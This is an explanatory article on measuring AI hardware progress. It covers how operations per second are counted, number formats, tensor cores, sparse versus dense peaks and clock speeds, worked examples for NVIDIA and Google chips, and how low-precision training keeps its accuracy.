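# Measuring AI hardware progress: floating-point operations versus tensor operations per second

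## What a chip's operations per second count

Companies train and run neural networks on specialized chips, mostly NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Analysts usually rank these chips by peak throughput, the number of additions and multiplications a chip could do each second if every arithmetic unit on it were busy at the quoted clock speed. They fit a growth rate to the figures for many chips, then use the result to estimate how much computing power an AI company has, to forecast how much it will have in a few years, or to judge which chips an export rule should cover.

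However, a single chip has several peak rates. NVIDIA's V100, a data-center GPU from 2017, has peaks of 15.7 trillion and 125 trillion operations per second. The lower figure is for floating-point operations that the chip's general-purpose circuits do on 32-bit numbers. The higher figure is for tensor operations, the additions and multiplications that separate circuits, built only for matrix multiplication, do on 16-bit numbers. Choosing between these figures, or comparing either with another chip's, requires knowing what counts as an operation in each case.

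### Operations and operations per second

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of floating-point numbers, which are the computer's version of scientific notation. The number of FLOP measures the amount of work in a computation, such as a training run. The number per second, written FLOP/s, measures a chip's speed. Dividing the work by the speed gives the shortest time the chip could take.

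The abbreviations are easy to misread. "FLOPS" with a capital S usually means the rate and "FLOPs" with a small s the count, but many authors don't follow this convention. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, also lists the petaflop/s-day, which is an amount of computation despite the "per second" in its name. It equals 10¹⁵ operations per second for the 86,400 seconds of a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The F stands for "floating-point", but many AI chips also calculate with integers, and people often call those operations FLOP too. The neutral terms are operations per second (OP/s) and TOPS, which means a trillion operations per second.

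### Counting a matrix multiplication

Almost all the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, so compute estimates rely mostly on the formula for the number of operations in a matrix product. Multiplying a matrix with m rows and k columns by one with k rows and n columns gives a product with m × n entries. To compute each entry, the chip multiplies the k numbers in a row of the left matrix by the k numbers in a column of the right one, pair by pair, and adds the results. This takes k multiplications and k − 1 additions, or k additions if the running total starts at zero. Each entry therefore takes about 2k operations, and the whole product takes about 2mnk.

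NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* reaches the same total by counting multiply-accumulates, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The matrix product needs m × n × k of them, and each counts as two operations. Hardware usually performs both steps in a single instruction. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that since 2010 NVIDIA's GPUs have used a fused multiply-add, which rounds once at the end instead of after each step. A fused multiply-add still counts as two operations. Some authors count a multiply-accumulate as one FLOP, so their figures need to be doubled before they are compared with figures that count it as two.

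A fully connected layer, the plainest kind of neural-network layer, is a matrix product with a little extra. Each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a constant, the bias. An activation function then adjusts each output on its own; the common ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* has an example with 1,024 inputs, 4,096 outputs and a batch of 512 examples that go through together. The inputs form a 512 × 1,024 matrix and the weights a 1,024 × 4,096 matrix, so the count is

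2 × 512 × 4,096 × 1,024 = 4,294,967,296,

or about 4.3 billion FLOP. (The bias supplies the one addition per entry that the strict count lacked, so here the formula is exact.) ReLU takes one comparison per output, about 2.1 million in all, which is 0.05% of the matrix count. In general the ratio is 1 to 2k: the wider the layer, the less anything except the matrix product matters to the total.

### How number formats divide their bits

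A chip's speed on those 4.3 billion operations depends heavily on how many bits each number uses. A floating-point number has a sign bit, some bits for the exponent and some for the fraction. For example, 6.5 is 1.625 × 2², so its exponent is 2 and its fraction is 0.625. More exponent bits widen the range of values a format can hold, and more fraction bits narrow the gaps between neighboring values. The last column of the table gives the number of distinct values from 1 up to, but not including, 2.

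| Format | Total bits | Sign / exponent / fraction | Largest value | Values from 1 up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 64 | 1 / 11 / 52 | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| FP32 | 32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 8.4 million |
| TF32 | 19 | 1 / 8 / 10 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1,024 |
| BF16 | 16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 128 |
| FP16 | 16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | 65,504 | 1,024 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 1 / 4 / 3 | 448 | 8 |
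| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 | 1 / 5 / 2 | 57,344 | 4 |
| FP4 | 4 | 1 / 2 / 1 | 6 | 2 |
| INT8 | 8 | whole numbers, −128 to 127 | 127 | 1 |

FP16 and BF16 are both 16 bits long but differ in range and precision. Markidis, Chien and colleagues (2018), in *NVIDIA Tensor Core Programmability, Performance & Precision*, point out that FP16 has only 1,024 values between each power of two and the next. Between 1,024 and 2,048 it can hold only whole numbers, near the top of its range it moves in steps of 32, and numbers above that range become infinity. BF16 trades three fraction bits for the range of FP32. TF32, despite its name, is only 19 bits long, with the range of FP32 and the precision of FP16.

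FP4 can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. It is usable because each small block of numbers shares a scale factor. According to *MpFA* (2026), which presents attention software for NVIDIA's 2024 Blackwell GPUs, the matrix hardware in those chips multiplies the scale back in as it calculates. The scale factors must be stored with the data, so each scaled 4-bit number takes up slightly more than 4 bits on average. INT8 has evenly spaced values and also relies on scaling. A chip's speed in these formats does not show how well a model trains or runs in them.

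Chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers partly because the circuits that multiply them take up less area. A multiplier works much like long multiplication on paper: it multiplies every bit of one fraction by every bit of the other and adds up the partial results. FP32 has 24 bits to multiply, including a leading 1 that the format doesn't store, so a simple multiplier forms 24 × 24 = 576 one-bit products. FP16 needs 11 × 11 = 121, and E4M3 needs 4 × 4 = 16. The total saving in area is smaller than these counts suggest, because the circuits that handle exponents, rounding and the running total shrink much less. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) states that the number of bits per value determines how many operations per second a given chip area can do.

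Shorter number formats can also speed up a chip by reducing the amount of data it has to move. The V100's memory delivers 900 gigabytes per second, which is 225 billion FP32 numbers or 450 billion FP16 numbers. A chip limited by its memory speed therefore runs faster with FP16, even if its arithmetic circuits are no faster.

### The tensor core

Epoch AI treats the circuit that does the arithmetic separately from the length and layout of the number. This distinction matters because "FP16" doesn't specify the circuit. The V100 can do FP16 arithmetic on either its general-purpose cores, which NVIDIA calls CUDA cores, or its tensor cores, and the speeds are very different.

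A general-purpose core does one FP32 multiply-accumulate per clock cycle. A tensor core multiplies small matrices with a single instruction. In the first generation, introduced with the V100, the instruction computed D = A × B + C, where all four are 4 × 4 matrices. Each of the 16 entries in the result takes four multiply-accumulates, so a tensor core does 64 per clock cycle, or 128 operations. A and B hold FP16 numbers. The core keeps each product at full precision and adds it to a total in FP32, according to NVIDIA's white paper on the chip (2017). So the label "FP16" on a tensor core's operations per second gives the format of the inputs, but often not of the sums.

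The saving comes largely from reuse. Sixty-four separate multiply-accumulates would require 192 input numbers, two factors and a running total for each. The tensor core takes in only 48, from A, B and C, and uses every entry of A and B four times. It also needs one instruction where general-purpose cores need many. NVIDIA describes the extra chip area and power as modest. It is assessing its own design, but the reuse makes the claim plausible.

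In practice, matrices are far larger than 4 × 4, so software splits them into tiles and feeds the tiles to the hardware. Matrix units also vary in size. The one in Google's original TPU is a 256 × 256 grid of multiply-accumulate circuits for 8-bit integers, 65,536 in total. NVIDIA's later tensor cores take larger matrices and more formats. Del Sozzo and colleagues list INT8, BF16, TF32 and FP64 among the additions, with 6-bit and 4-bit floating point following in 2024. FP8 came with the Hopper generation of 2022, whose main chip is the H100.

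### Which parts of a network use matrix units

Tensor cores can compute only matrix products. They can run fully connected layers, as well as convolutions, which are common in image models and which software can rewrite as matrix products. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, they can also compute the two large matrix products in attention, the step in which each token (a word or piece of a word) draws information from the others.

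Other circuits handle the remaining operations. General-purpose cores add arrays element by element, apply activation functions, normalize a layer's values and update the weights after a training step. They also do much of softmax, which turns raw scores into attention weights between the two attention products. Softmax's exponentials run on special function units, small circuits built for such functions.

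Operations other than matrix products make up a negligible share of the operation count but a large share of the running time. Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020), in *Data Movement Is All You Need*, profiled one layer of BERT, an early transformer from Google, during training on V100 GPUs. Matrix products accounted for 99.80% of the FLOP and 61.0% of the running time. Normalization, in which they include softmax, accounted for 0.17% of the FLOP and 25.5% of the time. Element-by-element operations accounted for the other 0.03% of the FLOP and 13.5% of the time.

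Those measurements come from 2020 software, which ran many small steps separately, writing results to memory and reading them back between steps. Newer software merges steps, but the gap has not closed. *ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) profiled a training step of a half-billion-parameter language model on H100s. Ordinary matrix products took 55.9% of the GPU's computing time, a merged attention routine took 16.6% and element-by-element work still took 24.4%. That model is small, and the 1-to-2k ratio suggests that the element-by-element share falls as layers get wider, so 24% is probably too high for a frontier model.

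Memory accounts for much of the gap. In the layer worked through above, ReLU has to read and write 2.1 million two-byte numbers, a total of 8.4 megabytes. At 900 gigabytes per second, that takes 9.3 microseconds. The matrix product would take 34 microseconds at 125 trillion operations per second. ReLU can therefore take about a quarter as long as the matrix product with only 0.05% of the operations, unless the software applies it before the outputs leave the chip.

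Softmax is also slow because it uses exponentials. GPUs group their cores into blocks called streaming multiprocessors. On the H100, each block can do 4,096 matrix operations per clock cycle but only 16 exponentials, according to *Integrated electro-optic attention nonlinearities for transformers* (2026), which proposes calculating exponentials with light instead. With a typical vector length of 128, each attention score requires 2 × 128 operations in each of the two matrix products, or 512 in total, plus one exponential. The matrix operations take an eighth of a cycle and the exponential takes a sixteenth, half as long. Yet in GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, softmax accounts for only 0.56% of the FLOP at an input length of 8,192 tokens.

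Chip designers have responded by raising exponential throughput. *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026) recounts that matrix throughput on Blackwell had grown much faster than exponential throughput, and that NVIDIA then doubled exponential throughput for key attention instructions in a revised version, Blackwell Ultra. For Rubin, the next generation, NVIDIA reports twice Blackwell's tensor throughput per clock cycle and two to four times its exponential throughput, depending on the format. Peak tensor figures do not include these gains in exponential throughput.

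### Deriving the V100's two peaks

Peak throughput is a product of three numbers:

peak = number of units × operations per unit per clock cycle × clock cycles per second

All the inputs for the V100 are in the comparison table of the white paper. The chip has 80 streaming multiprocessors, each with 64 general-purpose FP32 cores and 8 tensor cores, which makes 5,120 and 640. The boost clock, the highest speed NVIDIA quotes, is 1,530 MHz. Hence:

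- general-purpose cores, FP32: 5,120 × 2 × 1.53 × 10⁹ = 15.7 trillion FLOP/s
- tensor cores, FP16 inputs: 640 × 128 × 1.53 × 10⁹ = 125 trillion FLOP/s

NVIDIA publishes the same two results, 15.7 and 125 trillion. The calculation is still easy to get wrong, because the specifications contain other plausible numbers. The complete chip design has 84 multiprocessors and 672 tensor cores, but the V100 as sold uses only 80 and 640. Counting all 672 tensor cores would give 132 trillion. The clock varies too. PC Gamer's *Nvidia reveals Volta GV100 GPU and the Tesla V100* gives nearly 120 trillion for the tensor cores, because the announced clock was then 1,455 MHz. NVIDIA's datasheet also lists a second version of the card, for ordinary PCIe server slots, at 14 and 112 trillion. It has the same core counts, so its clock must be about 1,370 MHz.

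The formula also works per multiprocessor, which is how NVIDIA presents it for later chips. The A100, the V100's successor, has 108 multiprocessors at 1.41 GHz and a tensor peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s in FP16. Dividing that peak by the number of multiprocessors and the clock rate gives about 2,048 operations per multiprocessor per clock cycle, against 8 × 128 = 1,024 on the V100. The A100's peak is two and a half times the V100's because each multiprocessor does twice as many operations per cycle and there are 28 more of them, though the clock is slower.

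The V100's tensor peak is eight times its FP32 peak, partly because it uses a shorter number format. Markidis and colleagues give a figure of 31.4 trillion FLOP/s for FP16 on the general-purpose cores, which is double the FP32 peak because each number has half as many bits. Moving the work to the matrix units raises the rate by another factor of four.

Measured progress depends heavily on which peak rates are compared. The V100's predecessor, the P100 of 2016, had no tensor cores and an FP32 peak of 10.6 trillion operations per second. The V100's FP32 peak was 1.5 times the P100's, and its best FP16 rate was 6 times the P100's. NVIDIA's headline figure of 12 times compares the V100's FP16 tensor peak with the P100's FP32 peak.

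More than 99% of a transformer's arithmetic can run on tensor cores, which favors using the tensor figure. Running times are evidence against it, because the part of a job that isn't sped up limits the overall gain (Amdahl's law). In an illustration from *Tensor Core Performance*, a set of NVIDIA training slides, making matrix work six times faster makes the whole network less than twice as fast. The BERT measurements imply a larger gain. Matrix products took 61% of a layer's running time. Without tensor cores, they would have taken eight times as long and the whole layer 5.3 times as long, assuming that both kinds of core reach the same share of their peak.

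*Transformative AI and Compute* cites an estimate of 3.64 × 10²³ FLOP for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. A single V100 would need 735 years to do this much computation at its FP32 peak and 92 years at its tensor peak. The estimated training time therefore depends heavily on which peak is treated as the chip's speed for neural networks.

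## Reducing published specifications to comparable figures

Most estimates of hardware progress start from manufacturers' datasheets. Epoch AI, for example, uses them to fill in its database of more than 180 AI chips. One column of a datasheet can mix several kinds of peak, and the footnotes that tell them apart tend to disappear when someone copies the numbers. Before comparing two chips, an analyst should establish five things about each figure, in this order:

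1. the number format
2. whether matrix units or general-purpose cores do the work
3. whether the peak is dense or sparse
4. the clock speed behind it
5. whether it covers one die, one module or a whole rack

### Number format and type of circuit

The number format usually matters most. NVIDIA's product page for the H100 lists rates from 34 trillion operations per second in FP64 to 3,958 trillion in FP8 and INT8. Descriptions of a format can also mislead. The same page lists one petaflop (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) for "single-precision" matrix multiplication using TF32, but single precision normally means FP32, which is more precise. The petaflop figure is also a peak for sparse matrices, about twice what the chip can reach on ordinary ones.

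Mistakes about the type of circuit are harder to spot, because the format label stays the same. Epoch AI's table of chip performance has an FP16 series separate from its tensor-core series. In the FP16 series, the H100 has 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the rate of its general-purpose cores. The B200, a Blackwell chip from 2024, has 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a tensor rate. The B200 therefore looks 17 times as fast as the H100, although it is 2.2 times as fast in the tensor series.

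Comparing a chip's FP16 figure with its FP32 rate usually shows whether the FP16 figure is a tensor-core rate. On the V100, A100 and H100, general-purpose cores run FP16 at two to four times their FP32 rate, while tensor cores run FP16 at 8 to 16 times that FP32 rate. The B200's "FP16" figure is 35 times its FP32 figure in the same table, so it must be a tensor-core rate.

### Dense and sparse peaks

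Since the A100 of 2020, NVIDIA's tensor cores have had a faster mode for matrices that fit a pattern called 2:4 sparsity, which Del Sozzo and colleagues define as at least two zeros in every four consecutive values. To fit the pattern, a developer might change the weights 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and 0.7 to 0.9, 0, 0 and 0.7. The hardware stores the two remaining values and their positions, picks out the matching two values from the other matrix, and skips the other two multiplications, which halves the time. The sparse peak counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them, so an H100 that can do 1,979 trillion FP8 operations per second is rated at 3,958 trillion.

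Few workloads can use the doubled rate. Trained weights are rarely exactly zero, so a developer has to set half of them to zero and usually has to train the model further to recover the lost accuracy. Randomly placed zeros aren't enough, because if each weight had an even chance of being zero, 5 in 16 groups of four would have fewer than two. Training is a poor fit because the weights keep changing. The two matrix products in attention are also a poor fit, because the chip computes both of their input matrices afresh for each text. Del Sozzo and colleagues leave sparsity out of their main trends so that the trends are relevant to more kinds of work.

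The dense peak is normally half the sparse one. One exception is the B300, a 2025 chip from NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra generation. NVIDIA's specifications for an HGX board with eight B300s give an FP4 peak of 144 petaflops sparse and 108 dense, a ratio of 1.33 rather than 2. The order of the figures also varies, with the sparse figure first in the HGX table and the dense figure first in NVIDIA (2022), a technical post introducing the H100.

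### Clock speeds

Peak figures normally assume the boost clock. NVIDIA (2022) states in its H100 white paper that "peak clock" and "boost clock" mean the same thing for its data-center GPUs. But one chip can have two boost clocks. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Hopper chips have a separate boost clock for tensor cores in every format except FP64.

Applying the peak formula to the unrounded peaks in Glenn Lockwood's online notes on GPUs gives both clock speeds for the H100. The chip has 16,896 general-purpose cores that each do two FP32 operations per cycle, so an FP32 peak of 66.9 trillion operations per second implies a clock of 1.98 GHz. It also has 132 streaming multiprocessors that each do 4,096 dense FP16 tensor operations per cycle, so a dense peak of 989.4 trillion operations per second implies a clock of 1.83 GHz.

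The clock that a chip sustains under load depends on its power limit, its cooling and the job, and datasheets seldom give it. An analyst can, however, check that both figures are peaks at the boost clock rather than measurements. Lockwood notes that supercomputers built from H100s and H200s reach 55 to 59 trillion FLOP/s per GPU on Linpack, the FP64 benchmark used to rank supercomputers, which is 82–88% of the FP64 tensor peak. The clock is only one possible reason for the gap, but comparing those results with another chip's peak would understate the H100's relative performance by up to 18%.

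As with the V100, different versions of a chip can have different peaks. The B300 in NVIDIA's GB300 systems reaches 2,500 trillion FLOP/s in dense FP16, according to Lockwood, while the one on HGX boards reaches 2,250 trillion. The GB300 version can draw up to 1,400 watts, and its higher peak is most likely due to a higher clock speed. Specifications can also change before a chip is finished. The H100's expected FP32 peak was 60 trillion FLOP/s in 2022, but the finished chip's is 67 trillion.

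### Dies, modules and racks

A die is a single piece of silicon, and manufacturing equipment limits how large it can be. NVIDIA's recent data-center chips were already close to that limit, so for Blackwell the company joined two dies in one package. The B200's dense FP16 peak is 2.3 times the H100's, but each of its dies is only 1.14 times as fast as the H100's single die. The per-GPU ratio shows what a buyer gains from each GPU installed, while the per-die ratio is closer to the improvement in the silicon itself. Del Sozzo and colleagues count the package as one GPU, so part of the progress they measure comes from using more silicon per GPU.

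You can't always tell from a product's name how many chips a figure covers. An older NVIDIA datasheet lists the H100 NVL at 7,916 trillion INT8 operations per second and 188 gigabytes of memory, but those figures are for a pair of cards. The current product page lists 3,341 trillion and 94 gigabytes for one card. A reader who missed this difference would think the product had become less than half as fast.

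Published figures for larger systems multiply the peak for one GPU by the number of GPUs. In its 2022 post, NVIDIA rates a system of 256 H100s at one exaflop (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) of sparse FP8, which is 256 × 3,958 trillion. For Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, NVIDIA lists 50 petaflops in FP4 for one GPU, 3,600 for a rack of 72, and 2 zettaflops (2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s) for a site with 40,000. Both totals equal 50 petaflops per GPU, and all three figures are sparse peaks.

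### The H100's 59-fold speedup

These checks are needed because even careful sources make errors. Epoch AI writes on its page about number formats that the H100 is 59 times faster in INT8 than in FP32, but its own table lists 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in INT8 and 6.7 × 10¹³ in FP32, a ratio of about 30.

NVIDIA's H100 page has 3,958 trillion for INT8, with an asterisk, and 67 trillion for FP32, without one. The company's 2022 post separates the two INT8 peaks, giving preliminary values of 2,000 trillion dense and 4,000 trillion sparse. The 3,958 trillion is therefore the sparse peak, and the dense peak is half of it:

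- sparse INT8 against FP32: 3,958 ÷ 67 = 59.1
- dense INT8 against FP32: 1,979 ÷ 67 = 29.5

Sparsity accounts for the whole discrepancy. The general-purpose cores have no matching sparse mode for FP32, so the figure of 59 compares a sparse rate with a dense one.

The remaining factor of 30 comes mainly from differences in operations per cycle. In one cycle, a multiprocessor does 256 FP32 operations on its general-purpose cores. Its tensor cores do 2,048 in TF32, 4,096 in FP16 and 8,192 in INT8. Using tensor cores thus contributes a factor of 8, and going from TF32 to INT8 contributes another factor of 4, for a total of 32. The slower tensor clock reduces this to 29.6.

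The mistake seems to be confined to one sentence. Epoch AI also reports that, compared with non-tensor FP32, chips are on average about 6 times faster in TF32, 11 times faster in tensor FP16 and 13 times faster in tensor INT8. Its table lists dense rates for the H100 in all three tensor formats, so those averages are probably unaffected.

### How designers shift capacity between formats

Even after all five checks, the ratio between two chips' peaks can depend on the number format. The table gives dense peaks per GPU, in trillions of operations per second, from NVIDIA's specifications, with totals for eight GPUs divided by eight and sparse peaks converted to dense. The B300's INT8 peak is instead Lockwood's figure for the GB300 version, because NVIDIA rounds its own too heavily. The FP32 row is for general-purpose cores, the FP64 row gives the faster of each chip's native rates, and the other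 rows are for tensor cores.

| Format | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) | B300 (2025) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | none | 9,000 | 13,500 | 35,000 |
| FP8 | 1,979 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 17,500 |
| INT8 | 1,979 | 4,500 | 165 | 250 |
| FP16 / BF16 | 989 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| TF32 | 495 | 1,125 | 1,125 | 2,000 |
| FP32 | 67 | 75 | 75 | 130 |
| FP64 | 67 | 37 | 1.3 | 33 |

The large drop in the INT8 row is real, not a typing error. Epoch AI lists Blackwell Ultra at 1.6 × 10¹⁴ INT8 operations per second and the B200 at 4.5 × 10¹⁵, 28 times as many. NVIDIA's HGX table confirms the drop, listing sparse totals for eight GPUs of 3 quadrillion for Blackwell Ultra and 72 quadrillion for the B200. Epoch AI's Blackwell Ultra figure, doubled for sparsity and multiplied by eight, gives 2.6 quadrillion, which rounds to 3.

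Comparing a dense figure with a sparse one can distort the change between two chips. A table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists 4.5 quadrillion INT8 operations per second for the B200 and 0.319 quadrillion for the B300. The first figure is dense and the second sparse, so the apparent 14-fold cut understates the real one. The same table shows BF16 throughput more than doubling, from 2.25 to 5 petaflops, again because it compares a dense peak with a sparse one. On HGX boards, the two chips have the same BF16 rate.

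The B300's gain is in FP4. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that its FP4 peak is about 3.1 times its FP8 peak, whereas halving the number of bits usually doubles the rate. They use a rounded FP4 peak of 14,000 trillion operations per second. NVIDIA's table gives 13,500 trillion for FP4 and 4,500 trillion for FP8, a ratio of exactly 3.

FP64 throughput has fallen since the H100, but the size of the fall depends on which of the H100's cores are used for comparison. The H100 does 34 trillion FP64 operations per second on its general-purpose cores and 67 trillion on its tensor cores. The B200 has a single figure of 37 trillion for both, which is slightly faster than the H100's general-purpose cores but 45% slower than its tensor cores. The B300 is far slower than either, at about 1.3 trillion.

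According to Tom's Hardware, the B200 and B300 each have two dies of the maximum size, made with the same process. NVIDIA therefore had little extra room for circuits on the B300. It most likely made space for more FP4 arithmetic by removing circuits for INT8 and FP64, which most of the chip's customers need less.

As a result, a series in one format can reflect a designer's priorities more than progress in hardware. From the H100 to Rubin, the INT8 peak fell by a factor of 8 while the FP8 peak rose by a factor of almost 9, although both formats use 8 bits. An analyst also can't safely infer one format's growth from another's. Del Sozzo and colleagues omit FP8 and FP4, reasoning that their trends should follow from FP16. The rates did double with each halving of the bits up to the B200, but Rubin's FP8 rate is 4.4 times its FP16 rate.

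### Rubin's sparse and emulated peaks

NVIDIA lists Rubin's peak FP4 performance as 50 petaflops for inference (running a trained model) and 35 for training. According to the footnotes, the inference figure is sparse, the training figure is dense, and all the values are preliminary upper limits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* keeps the "with sparsity" label, but SiliconANGLE (2026) omits it and compares 50 petaflops with up to 10 for Blackwell, a fivefold gain. Blackwell's 10 petaflops is a dense figure, so the comparable gain, using Rubin's dense 35 petaflops, is 3.5-fold.

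Counting sparsity is easier to justify for Rubin than for earlier chips. SiliconANGLE attributes part of the chip's speed to "hardware-accelerated adaptive compression". This appears to be what ServeTheHome (2026) calls adaptive sparsity, in which the chip skips near-zero values in a 2:4 pattern while it runs the model. NVIDIA says most models need no changes or extra training for this. If so, Rubin would remove the main obstacle that kept developers from using sparsity before. The chip would still discard small values that aren't zero, so the result is an approximation whose accuracy depends on the model.

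The 50 petaflops is therefore best treated as an upper limit for inference, and the 35 petaflops as the figure to compare with other chips' dense peaks. NVIDIA doesn't always keep sparse and dense figures separate. A chart on its HGX page shows Rubin boards producing ten times as much text as B200 boards, but according to the caption, the Rubin boards use sparse FP4 and the B200 boards use dense FP4. This is a defensible forecast of what customers will get, but it doesn't measure growth in arithmetic capacity.

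NVIDIA also lists two FP64 figures for Rubin. The native rate is 33 trillion FLOP/s, half the H100's tensor rate. The other figure, 200 trillion FLOP/s, is three times the H100's tensor rate but applies only to matrix multiplication. It relies on emulation, in which software splits each long number into shorter pieces, multiplies the pieces on tensor cores and combines the results. An analyst could find that FP64 performance has halved or tripled since 2022, depending on which figure they use.

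In November 2026, NVIDIA announced a separate chip for scientific work, planned for release in 2028, according to Peddie's *Nvidia Rubin HPC targets scientific simulation* (2026). TechSpot's *Nvidia reveals Rubin HPC, a GPU with 50,000+ CUDA cores* (2026) reports that it will have more than 50,000 general-purpose cores, compared with 28,672 in the current Rubin. NVIDIA hasn't disclosed the chip's FP64 rate, which can't be calculated from the core count alone. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that two chip designs from the A100's generation had 32 and 2 FP64 cores per multiprocessor.

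### Ironwood against El Capitan

In April 2025, Google compared its new Ironwood TPU with El Capitan, then the world's fastest supercomputer. According to *Ironwood* (2025), a pod of 9,216 linked chips reaches 42.5 exaflops, more than 24 times El Capitan's 1.7 exaflops. The arithmetic is correct. At 4,614 trillion FLOP/s each, 9,216 chips total 42.5 exaflops, which is about 24.4 times El Capitan's more exact score of 1.742 exaflops.

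El Capitan's figure is for FP64 and Google's is for FP8 (Data Center Dynamics, *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood*, 2025). Google's figure is also a theoretical peak, while El Capitan's is a sustained result on Linpack. Timothy Prickett Morgan of The Next Platform, a trade publication, called the comparison "perfectly silly" (quoted in TechRadar, *Google says its AI behemoth is 24x faster than the world's best*, 2025).

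Prickett Morgan compared the two machines' peaks at the same precision. El Capitan's 44,544 AMD MI300A chips have a combined FP8 peak of 87.36 exaflops, 2.05 times the Ironwood pod's. The ratio is the same in FP16, at 43.68 exaflops against 21.26. The El Capitan figures are dense peaks, since Epoch AI's table lists the MI300A at 9.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in tensor FP16, which comes to 43.7 exaflops for 44,544 chips. El Capitan's FP8 peak is 50 times its Linpack score, so when FP8 peaks are compared, Ironwood has about half of El Capitan's throughput instead of the 24-fold lead Google gave it.

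The corrected totals still need to be compared per chip, because El Capitan has almost five times as many chips as an Ironwood pod. Ironwood's FP8 peak is 4,614 trillion FLOP/s per chip, 2.4 times the 1,961 trillion of El Capitan's MI300A. El Capitan is still cheaper per FLOP/s. Prickett Morgan estimates that it cost $600 million to build and that an Ironwood pod costs $445 million, or about $14 and $21 per trillion FLOP/s in FP16, respectively.

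## Deciding how much a low-precision operation should count

From the B200 to the B300, the dense FP4 peak rose by half while the FP16 peak stayed the same. An analyst who counts every operation equally finds 50% progress, and one who counts only FP16 operations finds none. Choosing between these answers requires knowing whether an FP4 operation does as much for a model as an FP16 operation, which the specifications don't show.

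An exchange rate expresses how much a low-precision operation should count relative to an FP16 operation. If developers need r times as many operations in a low-precision format as in FP16 to produce an equally good model, each low-precision operation counts as 1/r of an FP16 operation. For example, if they need 25% more operations, each one counts as 0.8 of an FP16 operation.

### Counting everything equally or fixing the format

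Counting all operations equally gives every format the same weight. This ignores the fact that rounding can damage a model. It also ignores the fact that some parts of a model don't work in the shortest formats, so a chip can't run a whole training job at its FP4 peak. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to "Huang's law", a popular measure of NVIDIA's progress, because it mixes formats from FP16 down to FP4. They calculate that mixing formats nearly doubles the estimated rate of progress.

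One approach is to track each format separately, so an FP16 trend excludes speedups from shorter formats. This compares like with like but leaves out gains that developers use. Epoch AI equates the average speedup from lower-precision formats with three to nine years of ordinary progress in FP32. The result also depends on which format the analyst tracks. In INT8, for example, the B300 is 96% slower than the B200.

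### How low-precision training keeps its accuracy

In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and the software calculates the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted each next token. The software then computes a gradient for every weight, which shows how to change that weight to lower the loss. Each linear layer needs three matrix products per step: one for its outputs, one for the gradients of its inputs and one for the gradients of its weights. Mixed-precision training computes these products using numbers with fewer bits and keeps higher precision for the operations that need it.

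Micikevicius, Narang and colleagues set out the basic method for training with FP16 in *Mixed Precision Training* (2017). They kept a master copy of the weights in FP32 and rounded it to FP16 for each matrix product. The FP32 copy preserves small updates that FP16 would lose. Just above 1, FP16 values are about 0.001 apart, so an update of 0.0001 to a weight of 1 would be rounded away every time it was applied. In FP32, ten such updates add up to 0.001.

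Small gradients can also round to zero in FP16. Its smallest positive value is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a gradient of 2 × 10⁻⁸ is lost. Loss scaling multiplies the loss by a constant before the software calculates the gradients, which multiplies every gradient by the same constant. With a constant of 8, the gradient becomes 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ and no longer rounds to zero. The software then divides the gradients by 8 before it updates the master weights. This change was enough to fix the training of an object detector that had diverged in FP16, meaning that its loss rose instead of falling. BF16 has the range of FP32, so it rarely needs loss scaling.

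Running totals need more precision than the numbers that go into them. Above 2,048, FP16 values are at least 2 apart, so a total that reaches 2,048 stays there if every further product is 1. The method therefore adds up the products in FP32. Accumulation can still lose precision with newer formats. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the tensor cores of DeepSeek's H800 GPUs kept only about 14 bits of the running total when multiplying FP8 numbers, and that the error reached nearly 2% in sums of 4,096 products. To reduce the error, DeepSeek moved the partial sums to FP32 registers after every 128 products.

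NVIDIA had a related problem with Nemotron 3 Ultra, a language model with 550 billion parameters trained mostly in FP4. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) traces a divergence after about 8 trillion tokens to a switch from FP32 to BF16 for adding up the output layer's gradients, which engineers had made to save time. Two auxiliary prediction tasks contributed to those gradients with a weight of only 0.05 each, and BF16 lost contributions that small. The failure came from these 16-bit sums rather than the 4-bit products, and training recovered after the engineers returned to an earlier checkpoint and to FP32.

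### Block scaling and the FP4 recipe

Loss scaling applies one constant to everything, but FP8 and FP4 have so little range or precision that software usually scales each matrix, or each block of values within it, separately. DeepSeek-V3 uses one scale factor for each 128 × 128 block of weights and one for each run of 128 activations, the values that pass between layers. The FP4 formats use smaller blocks. In MXFP4, an industry standard, 32 values share a scale that must be a power of two. In NVIDIA's NVFP4, 16 values share an FP8 scale, and the whole matrix also has an FP32 scale. With the block scales included, MXFP4 uses 4.25 bits per value and NVFP4 uses 4.5.

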